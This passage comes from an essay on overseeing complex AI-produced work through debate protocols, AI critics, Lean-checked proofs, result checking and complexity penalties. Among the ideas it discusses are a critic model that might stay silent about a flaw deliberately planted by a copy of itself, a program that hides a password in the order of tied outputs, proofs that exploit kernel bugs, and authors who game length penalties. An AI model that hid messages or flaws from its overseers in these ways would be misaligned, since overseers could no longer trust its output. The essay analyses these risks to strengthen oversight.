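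Some claims about code could be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the author supply enough tests to show that the program probably behaves as intended, even if the critic doubts any single test. Such tests could support the claim that a program handles ordinary inputs correctly, but not the claim that no line of it copies passwords, because one such line would make that claim false.

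### Can better rules remove the need for stability?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same kind of argument, and proves that better rules alone can't extend them much further. The prover divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the process repeats until a person can judge the result.

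Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, when most don't. It must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counted as support, so a paper picked at random from that group has at least a 25% chance of being misreported. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could mean that most don't. The critic would have to check all 50, so the argument fails under the rules without any paper being checked.

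Li and colleagues prove that each run of this protocol exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that probability is 1/64, so about 190 runs would give a 95% chance of exposing a wrong answer. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every question at the bottom of three levels would take 970,299 judgments. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

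They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the checker learns about human judgments only by asking for them. In the earlier example, where the argument needs all of its 400 steps, the checker needs at least 360 judgments even with an honest critic helping. That is the minimum for being right at least 95% of the time, both when the argument is sound and when it isn't.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar limit without using debate. In their setup, one prover answers a verifier's questions. Their main method works if the final result stays the same when a small share of the judgments are wrong. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every calculation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

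Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making judgments more reliable by asking several people and taking the majority view. This helps when judges are careless, but an argument that needs all 400 of its steps still fails if one of them is false. They suggest leaving such arguments in mathematics to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

These limits apply to a critic that cannot recognize the false step on its own. A critic with relevant knowledge may notice that step 217 looks wrong and point the judge to it. Researchers have to measure how often real critics can do this, because it doesn't follow from the theory.

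### How well do AI critics work?

The best recent evidence comes from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, for which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models in 2026. In each pair, the stronger model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, and the weaker one judged whether the answers were correct. In one condition, the stronger model defended its own answer. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and argued that the answer was right or wrong.

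The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached the right verdict in a debate.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% |
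| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, but in only one of the three that worked on code. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of summarizing them. This explanation is reasonable, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

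In one successful case, a program had to build a tree (a branching structure) whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1, but the program refused only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave the example of three nodes with a requested total of 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked through the example and rejected the program.

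In a case from one of the weaker pairs, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special case for zero, which the code did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. The critic had found the flaw, but the judge still had to check the code to confirm it.

Longer debates made little difference. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. The gradual narrowing that the theory depends on therefore contributed almost nothing here. But the judge could see the entire problem and answer, which were far shorter than a large pull request. The experiment shows that a critic can help a judge who missed a flaw they could have found alone. It is weaker evidence that a critic can help when the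 argument is too long to read.

The critic was also a copy of the model that wrote the answer, but it still caught mistakes. This weakens Liu's objection that Claude reviewing Claude is a closed loop, at least for unintentional errors. If the model had added a flaw on purpose, a copy of it might have had the same reason not to report it.

AI reviewers are already common on GitHub. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found AI reviews on 248,641 (8.8%) of the 2.83 million pull requests it identified as coming from coding agents. In 84% of these, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. The first review typically arrived within minutes.

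These figures measure how often AI reviews happen, not how many flaws they catch. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite a finding that developers accept only a minority of suggestions from CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. Developers might ignore a suggestion because it is wrong or trivial, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether the reviewer finds serious problems.

### Does debate help human judges?

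*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. That improvement is large, but it is relative to the judges' own earlier beliefs, so some of it might have come from hearing any relevant information, even from one adviser.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with advice from a single adviser. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about difficult questions on science fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

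The reasons for the judges' mistakes are also encouraging for debate. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have caught. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser might do even better. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate was no better than a single adviser.

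These judges could understand the information they were missing, and one well-chosen quotation could often give them what they needed. A reviewer facing an unfamiliar program has the whole text but can't follow it. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots that were closer to this situation. Five people who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a short function would produce. With two AI debaters, they were right in 8 of 10 cases in each pilot. With a single AI adviser, they were right in 10 of 10 cases in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second.

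Debate did worse on these numbers, but ten cases per condition are too few to support a firm conclusion, and both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same question. The dishonest models were also unpersuasive. One adviser defended a wrong answer by appealing to the "metaphorical" meaning of the code, and the judge rejected the argument. The author doesn't consider the result evidence against debate, because the test needed persuasive dishonest models and didn't have them, but the result isn't evidence for debate either.

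A debate can also become too long to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises this concern and proposes that the AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement, using methods from human mediation. This might shorten the discussion, but two systems that share a mistake could agree on it quickly. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges lost a small fraction of a point for each extra round. A third of their mistakes in debates came after they stopped too soon, either after one round or just after changing their minds.

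### What could debate do for a plan that nobody can test?

Suppose the AI system that proposes a new way to run a national power grid supports its plan only with a long argument about the consequences. The argument rests on 40 conditions, such as demand staying within a certain range and operators responding in time. If the plan fails when any condition fails, *ρ* is 40, and a critic who can't tell which condition is false is of little help.

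Small disagreements would also matter a lot. If the conditions are independent and each has a 99% chance of holding, the plan has a 67% chance of working. At 98% each, it has a 45% chance. To decide whether the plan will probably work, the judge would have to tell a 99% chance from a 98% chance for events that haven't happened yet. I doubt anyone can do this reliably, however good the debaters are.

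The overseer can ask for a plan with more slack. Suppose the system adds spare capacity and backup procedures, so that the grid keeps running if any ten of the 40 conditions fail. A plan that won't work must then have at least 11 false conditions, so *ρ* falls to 40/11, or about 3.6. Checking ten conditions at random has about a 98% chance of finding a false one in such a plan, compared with 25% if the original plan has a single false condition. The added slack also makes the plan safer, though the spare capacity costs money.

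The judge still has to be right about the conditions that come up. If most engineers share a mistaken belief about how operators behave in an emergency, asking more engineers won't reveal it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open how their theory should handle judges who are wrong about some questions.

Slack also doesn't help with the claim that the plan contains nothing harmful. Forty backup procedures can make a blackout unlikely, but one instruction could still give an outsider control of the grid. The claim depends on every part of the plan, so it is as fragile as a mathematical proof. Unlike a proof, it can't be checked by software, because no proof checker can settle what an instruction will lead people to do. A capable critic might still recognize a dangerous instruction, which may be much easier to spot than a factor of RSA-2048. If the critic finds nothing, the overseer can't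 tell whether the plan is safe or the critic missed a harmful instruction.

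## Does a computer-checked proof make complexity harmless?

A computer-checked proof makes complexity mostly harmless if the only question is whether a theorem is true. Software can check every step of a proof that is millions of lines long, so a person has to read only the claim it is supposed to prove. Proofs about programs give less protection, because a program can meet its specification and still do something its users don't want. Neither kind of check shows why the result is true.

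Debate works badly for arguments that depend on every step, because the critic may not know which step is false. Proof-checking software avoids this problem by checking every step.

### How a proof assistant works

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. As Nesterov explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), each statement *B* must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Anyone can check such a list without understanding it. Mathematicians rarely write proofs this way, because spelling out every step makes them enormously long.

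A proof assistant is software for writing and checking proofs at this level of detail. Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, uses a different logical system from Hilbert's, but the idea is the same. An author, human or AI, writes the argument in Lean's language, and one part of the software expands it into basic steps. A small program, the kernel, then checks each step. If another part of Lean makes a mistake, or the author tries to cheat, the kernel should reject the result.

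A reviewer who checks only a sample of the steps is more likely to miss a single flaw as a proof gets longer, but a proof checker's kernel always catches it if the kernel works properly.

AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

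A long proof takes more computing power and memory to check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's proof and quickly running out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Length doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can reduce the number of people able to confirm it.

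### What does a person still have to read?

The kernel can't check whether a proof establishes the statement people care about. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but applies to the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

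People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. If the author had excluded zero but required *n* to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be true and far easier to prove than the full theorem. Fermat proved the case *n* = 4, which implies the result for every other multiple of 4. The kernel would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

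The reader also has to check the definitions the statement uses. Many are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts review. But the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups, needs many definitions that Mathlib lacks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a proof of 43.1 million lines. According to Buzzard, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its main statement means. At 500 lines an hour, a person could read those in about 11 hours, though advanced mathematics would surely take longer. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

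Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right. If one group on the list had the wrong definition, the list would probably be incomplete, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because a list with extra groups can still be complete.

Finally, the reader has to check the axioms. Mathlib uses three standard ones, named in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Lean lets authors add others, so someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

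A person can do all this for a proof they didn't write. AI agents found the proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) and wrote them in Lean, while the human author checked the main definitions and statements. Some of the formal results take theorems from other papers as assumptions, so a reader has to look for those too.

### Comparing a proof with an agreed statement

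Software can check that a submission proves the right statement if someone has written that statement separately. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, puts the theorem in one file and the agent's proof in another. The agent may add its own definitions and intermediate results but may not change the theorem or introduce axioms.

Tools such as Comparator check a submission against the agreed statement. SafeVerify, which *Lea* (2026) cites, rechecks the proof with the kernel, compares the statements and allows only approved axioms. It helps if the overseer settles the statement before the proof arrives, because the verifier then moves first, as in the prover-verifier game, and the prover can't choose an easier target.

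Without this comparison, "checked in Lean" can be misleading. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a hurried reader could easily assume that it did.

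### Can a false proof get past the kernel?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for turning one whole number into another. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual definition, and that an outdated copy of nanoda had a different bug that made it accept the same proof. De Moura, who created Lean, says the team produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

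In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that such bugs show the weakness of the whole approach. The kernel is software, and it depends on a compiler and an operating system that could also have faults. A single false theorem in a shared library lets anyone prove anything, and the chance of a false theorem getting in grows as AI produces more proofs that nobody reads.

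That danger is real but has little to do with the length of a proof. Another programmer reduced the Collatz trick to a short proof of a contradiction, so a cheating author wouldn't need millions of lines. An honest author was unlikely to trigger the bug, because doing so meant sending a specially built definition straight to the kernel. A long proof makes the trick harder for people to find, but they can rerun the proof on a repaired checker without knowing where the trick is.

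Experts disagree about how much a second checker adds. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that a specialized OpenAI model had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. The model found these mistakes in a deliberate search for bugs, not in false proofs in circulation, but they are good evidence that a second checker can help.

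*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner calls the fear of AI agents secretly exploiting kernel bugs "theoretical" and says he had not seen an agent try it unless someone had asked it to.

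### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The problem dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all of the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument.

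Reading the code at 500 lines an hour would take 34,000 hours, or about 17 working years. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof in a statement the next day. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Mathlib library, endorsed the statement.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked the proof. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and Comparator and another tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people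 compiled the code. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers then accepted the proof.

Claude had helped write both the proof and con-leche, so if con-leche had been the only checker, Claude would have been partly checking its own work. But third parties had written some of the other checkers, in several programming languages, and those also accepted the proof.

The proof is probably much longer than it needs to be. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and the true figure was 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge also joked about having maximized the length, and wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Nobody has produced a shorter version, so the excess is unknown. If someone did add length on purpose, it seems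 to have been Alpöge having fun, and it didn't affect whether the checkers accepted the proof.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that readers using AI models found apparent problems in the draft within hours. The human-written draft is about a sixty-fourth as long as the computer-checked proof and much easier to read, but mathematicians can rely only on the computer-checked proof.

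However, few people can say why the hypothesis is true. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects extracting the ideas to take years.

### Is AI-written Lean longer than it needs to be?

AI-written proofs are often longer than they need to be, though estimates of the excess vary a lot. In March 2026, Math Inc. announced an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions. It was about 500,000 lines long, and pruning later cut it to about 200,000, so at least 60% of the original was unnecessary. A month earlier, Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, had expected AI-written proofs to be about ten times as long as they should be.

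Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. One measure was how much of the possible shortening a proof had achieved by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. Roughly, if a proof needs the same piece 11 times, reuse can remove ten copies, and removing only three gives a score of 30%. OpenAI's proofs scored 31%, compared with 73% for Mathlib.

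Many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs were also unnecessary. Removing them would make 40% of the proofs smaller, compared with 13% in Mathlib. But Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they use more automation, commands that make Lean search for the steps itself. Among proofs that used no automation, the gap in achieved shortening was narrower, at 55% against 86%.

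*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) examines how easily other authors could reuse parts of a library. It compares Mathlib with two other libraries in which people review every contribution, and with four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line review. An inline claim is a fact that the author proves inside another proof, where nobody else can use it. A private item is one the author has marked as unavailable to other files.

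| Library | Written by | Lines | Inline claims per theorem | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 2.36 million | 0.21 | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 49,000 | 0.31 | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 207,000 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 713,000 | 0.81 | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 6.5 million | 0.89 | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.84 million | 1.61 | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 1.81 million | 3.22 | 37.1% |

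The median proof was 22 to 49 tokens (words and symbols) long in the AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in the others. Some of this difference probably comes from what the proofs are for. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. But only 3.3% of the archive's items are private, so the proofs' purpose doesn't explain why AI systems make so much of their work unavailable to others.

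A proof may need all of its inline claims and private items, so they are not excess in themselves. But they may force the next author to prove the same fact again. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Extra length also makes independent checking harder. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't work for the largest projects. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. If a proof is so long that only its author has the resources to check it, everyone else has to take the author's word for the result.

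### Is a proof that nobody understands worth having?

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against formal proofs about programs on the grounds that proof is a social process. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem after people have read its proof, criticized it, generalized it and used it. DeMillo and Lipton now apply the same argument to AI-written mathematics, and say that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

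One of their examples is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the result is 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians argued over counterexamples for about a century before they settled which solids the formula was about. A proof checker can't settle this question, because it needs a definition to start with.

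This objection is strong when the concepts are new, but it is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before Alpöge and Claude proved it.

DeMillo and Lipton also object that a machine-checked proof conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They value proofs for the techniques others can learn from them. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that readers can in principle go through an ordinary proof themselves, so it gives them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word.

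Even granting all this, correctness may be valuable without understanding. Since 1859, mathematicians have wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Many results assume the hypothesis, and a proof would remove that assumption. DeMillo and Lipton reply that interesting work of this kind is valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. That is correct, but until someone proves the hypothesis, mathematicians can't use those results to establish how the prime numbers actually behave.

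Social review can also miss errors. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which spans thousands of journal pages. Few people could have gone through it all. While formalizing it, Cureton and colleagues found an issue in one of the published arguments and had to use a different argument.

An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can accept a computer-checked proof that nobody understands. Learning from the proof will take more work, some of which may be cutting out excess. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues) argues that human mathematics is distinctive in how far definitions and lemmas can compress it. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that an unreadable proof may have a shorter equivalent that is easier to understand. If so, knowing that the long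 version is correct helps, because nobody risks spending years explaining a false proof.

### What does a proof about a program leave out?

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input, which no set of tests can do. But it covers only the properties stated in the specification.

Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts a list of customers by surname, and a proof that the output is always in order. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The overseer then adds that the output must contain the same customers as the input. This rules out the empty list, but the program could still take a week to run or send a copy of the list to an outsider.

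The program could hide a message in a correct output. When two customers share a surname, either order is allowed, so the program can use the order to convey one bit. With 64 such pairs, it could encode an eight-character password, and anyone who knew the code could read the password from the sorted list. The overseer can prevent this, if someone thinks of it, by requiring customers with the same surname to stay in their original order, which leaves only one correct output for each input.

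Con-leche shows how a real specification can leave things out. Its proof establishes that it never accepts a contradiction, but a program that rejects everything would meet that specification too. People know that con-leche also accepts good proofs because they have run it on all of Mathlib.

Con-leche's proof also doesn't cover the compiler and other software needed to run the checker. To reduce the risk of a bug there, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, then used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug, so checking a proof with both gives much better protection, though not certainty.

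For most programs, even writing the specification is difficult. A specification for the Bun rewrite might have required the new version to behave exactly like the old one on every input. That would have ruled out the nineteen regressions, but it would also have preserved the 128 bugs that the rewrite fixed.

Formal proofs can rule out particular harms. If the overseer can define "this program never opens a network connection", a proof can cover every line, including lines that nobody has read. For a claim like this, which depends on every part of the program, a proof works much better than debate. However, nobody has a definition of "this program does nothing harmful" that a proof could use.

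### Checking each result instead

An overseer doesn't need a proof about a program if each of its outputs is easy to check. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea, called result checking, in the 1980s. For the sorting program, a few lines of code can confirm that a list is in order, contains the right customers and keeps those with the same surname in their original order. The overseer could then trust every list that passed, even if the sorting program were a million lines long and impossible to follow.

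Lean's kernel also checks each proof without relying on its author to be trustworthy, as does the verifier for greatest common divisors that Amit and colleagues used.

Result checking adds work every time the program runs, and it finds a mistake only after the program has made it. That is acceptable for a program that sorts a customer list, because someone can sort the list again by another method, but not for a program that controls an aircraft. Many outputs also have no quick check. A plan for a power grid, for example, is itself the kind of complex work that reviewers struggle to check.

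Breitner tried both approaches for Lean. The first checker justified every step it took in a simpler logical system. This would have guaranteed each proof the checker accepted, but shown little about the checker as a whole. It could handle a sizable part of Mathlib, but Breitner abandoned it because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. The second, Con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers every run, and it checks Mathlib with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

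A result checker doesn't detect what else a program does while producing its output. The sorting program could return a perfect list and still send a copy to an outsider, so an overseer who can't read the program should also run it without network access. Formal proofs need the same precaution, because compiling Lean code can run other code on the reader's machine. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's Fermat proof in an isolated environment in case it did something like deleting files. The final checks of the Riemann proof used an exported copy that contained only the proof steps, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

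## How can unnecessary complexity be penalized without penalizing hard work?

The fairest penalty applies only to complexity that somebody has shown to be removable, by producing a simpler version that does the same job. A penalty on total length is easier to apply, but on a hard task it falls mostly on lines the work needs. Authors can game a length penalty by writing dense code, and they can game a penalty on removable complexity by writing code that nobody manages to simplify.

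Length does little harm in a computer-checked proof, but people still have to read most code, specifications and plans. To reduce that reading, an overseer first needs a way to measure how much the author could have left out.

### Do complexity scores show how hard code is to understand?

Cyclomatic complexity, one of the oldest scores still in use, is the number of independent paths through a function. It equals the number of decisions (each "if", loop or case) plus one. A function that only calls Python's built-in `max` has no decisions, so it scores 1. A hand-written version with three decisions (a check for empty lists, a loop and a comparison inside the loop) scores 4.

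Halstead measures count symbols instead. Operators are symbols such as = and ×, and operands are the names and numbers they act on. Let *N* be the total number of symbols, *n* the number of different ones, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of different operators and operands, and *N*₂ the total number of operands. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025) gives the formulas:

- **Volume:** *V* = *N* log₂ *n*
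- **Difficulty:** *D* = (*n*₁/2) × (*N*₂/*n*₂)
- **Effort:** *E* = *D* × *V*

The line "cube = side × side × side" has seven symbols, four of them different, so its volume is 14. Its difficulty is 2 and its effort is 28. The line "area = width × height" has a volume of about 11.6, a difficulty of 1 and an effort of about 11.6. The first line is unlikely to take anyone 2.4 times as much effort to understand.

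The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is for a reader to understand. It adds one point for each break in the code's straight-line flow, and extra points when one structure is nested inside another. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) compares two short functions. One uses an "if" inside a loop to pick the prime numbers from a list. The other chooses what to do from a flat list of two cases and a default. Both have two decisions, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 3. But the first has a cognitive complexity of 3 (one for the loop and two for the nested "if"), while the second has a cognitive complexity of 1.

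The same researchers pooled ten studies with about 24,000 measurements of how well people understood 427 pieces of code. Cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took and with how understandable they rated the code, but results were mixed for whether they understood it correctly. Correct understanding matters more to an overseer, because a slow reviewer can still catch a mistake that someone who misunderstands the code may approve.

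Older scores have a weaker record. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study of 121 measures in which none captured understandability, although a reanalysis found a small correlation when it combined several. In a programming exam, cyclomatic complexity predicted how well students could work out a program's output by hand, but not how well they could explain its purpose. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) cites models that predicted reading time from such scores with an average error of about 30%.

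A penalty on cyclomatic complexity would mostly penalize length. According to *Back to the Future* (2026), cyclomatic complexity rises closely with the number of lines, and a line count often predicts as well or better. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity scores added little information beyond size.

An overseer could instead ask an AI judge to rate readability, but the evidence for this is no better. In one test that Kadam cites, AI ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python, while an older formula had a correlation of 0.31 for Java. AI judges also change their scores when someone renames variables or adds comments, and they rate longer explanations of code higher, although developers prefer shorter ones.

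### Can anyone measure excess exactly?

Excess avoids some of these problems because it compares a piece of work with another version of the same work. If a 60-line program does everything that a 300-line one does, the excess is at least 80%. It could be higher, because someone might later find a 40-line version.

No general method can find the shortest version of every program. A tool that could do so would also reveal whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. To test a program *P*, someone could write a second program that runs *P*, discards its output and prints "done" if *P* finishes. If *P* does finish, the tool would shorten the second program to one that prints "done". If *P* never finishes, the second program runs forever without printing anything, and the tool would shorten it to one of the smallest endless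 loops, which are easy to recognize.

For formal proofs, a computer could in principle use Lean to check every shorter text. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ texts of only 20 words, so this won't work in practice. An overseer can often show that a piece of work is longer than necessary, but rarely that it is as short as possible.

*LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that searches for shorter versions of Lean proofs. The program tries to replace longer passages with one of 15 standard commands, deletes facts that the proof never uses, and merges repeated ones. Lean then checks the edited proof. Because the edits don't change the theorem's statement, a shortened proof that passes this check still proves the same theorem.

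One pass removed 19.7% of the tokens from 351 proofs that Goedel-Prover-V2, an AI prover, wrote for competition problems. It removed 6.1% from the same prover's solutions to 19 problems from the Putnam, a harder university competition. In a sample of 5,789 Mathlib files, it removed only 0.27%.

These figures are minimums, because one edit can make another possible. When Bourigault ran the program repeatedly until nothing changed, the reductions for the two sets of AI proofs rose to 27.5% and 16.1%. ProofOptimizer, a different tool, reports reductions of 87.9% and 57.2% for the same prover and the same two collections of problems, though it used other samples of proofs and averaged the results differently. The estimate of excess therefore depends heavily on the method used to find it.

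The comparison with Mathlib may also be slightly unfair. The program mostly leaves a step alone if the author named a particular lemma in it, because specific steps are easier to maintain. This may protect carefully written proofs. The program also removed little from some AI proofs, saving 1.3% on Putnam solutions by another prover, AxiomProver, and at most 0.5% on Olympiad solutions by a third, Aristotle.

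Bourigault doesn't claim that the shorter proofs are easier to read. A single command that tells Lean to search for the steps can replace ten lines of explicit reasoning. The reader then learns less, and Lean's kernel may have more steps to check.

The low reuse in OpenAI's proofs, which achieve 31% of the possible shortening compared with Mathlib's 73%, also looks different in absolute terms. For each proof, Aryal calculates three sizes: *S* with every repeated piece written out in full, *A* with the author's own reuse, and *G* when a program names every repeated piece worth naming. The percentage is

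realized share = Σ log₂(*S*/*A*) / Σ log₂(*S*/*G*),

where the sums run over all the proofs.

For OpenAI's proofs, the two logarithms average 0.035 and 0.115, which means reuse makes a typical proof about 2% smaller and could have made it about 8% smaller. The corresponding figures for Mathlib are about 2% and 3%. OpenAI's proofs miss most of the possible reduction, but that reduction is small. This measure counts only exact repeats, so it would not detect a general lemma that could replace several similar arguments.

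Human-reviewed work can also contain many unnecessary steps. One Mathlib proof, about a table of numbers called the *E*₈ Cartan matrix, has 561,653 steps but needs only 21,052, so 96% of its steps are unnecessary. An automated command generated the repeated steps, so people who read the proof's source text don't see them. An overseer who wants to save reviewers' time should measure the text that reviewers read.

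### What should the penalty charge for?

Suppose a model earns 1 point for each program that passes its tests. On an easy task, it writes 300 lines where 60 would be enough. On a hard task, it writes 3,000 lines where 2,850 would be enough. In the first program, 80% of the lines are unnecessary, compared with 5% in the second.

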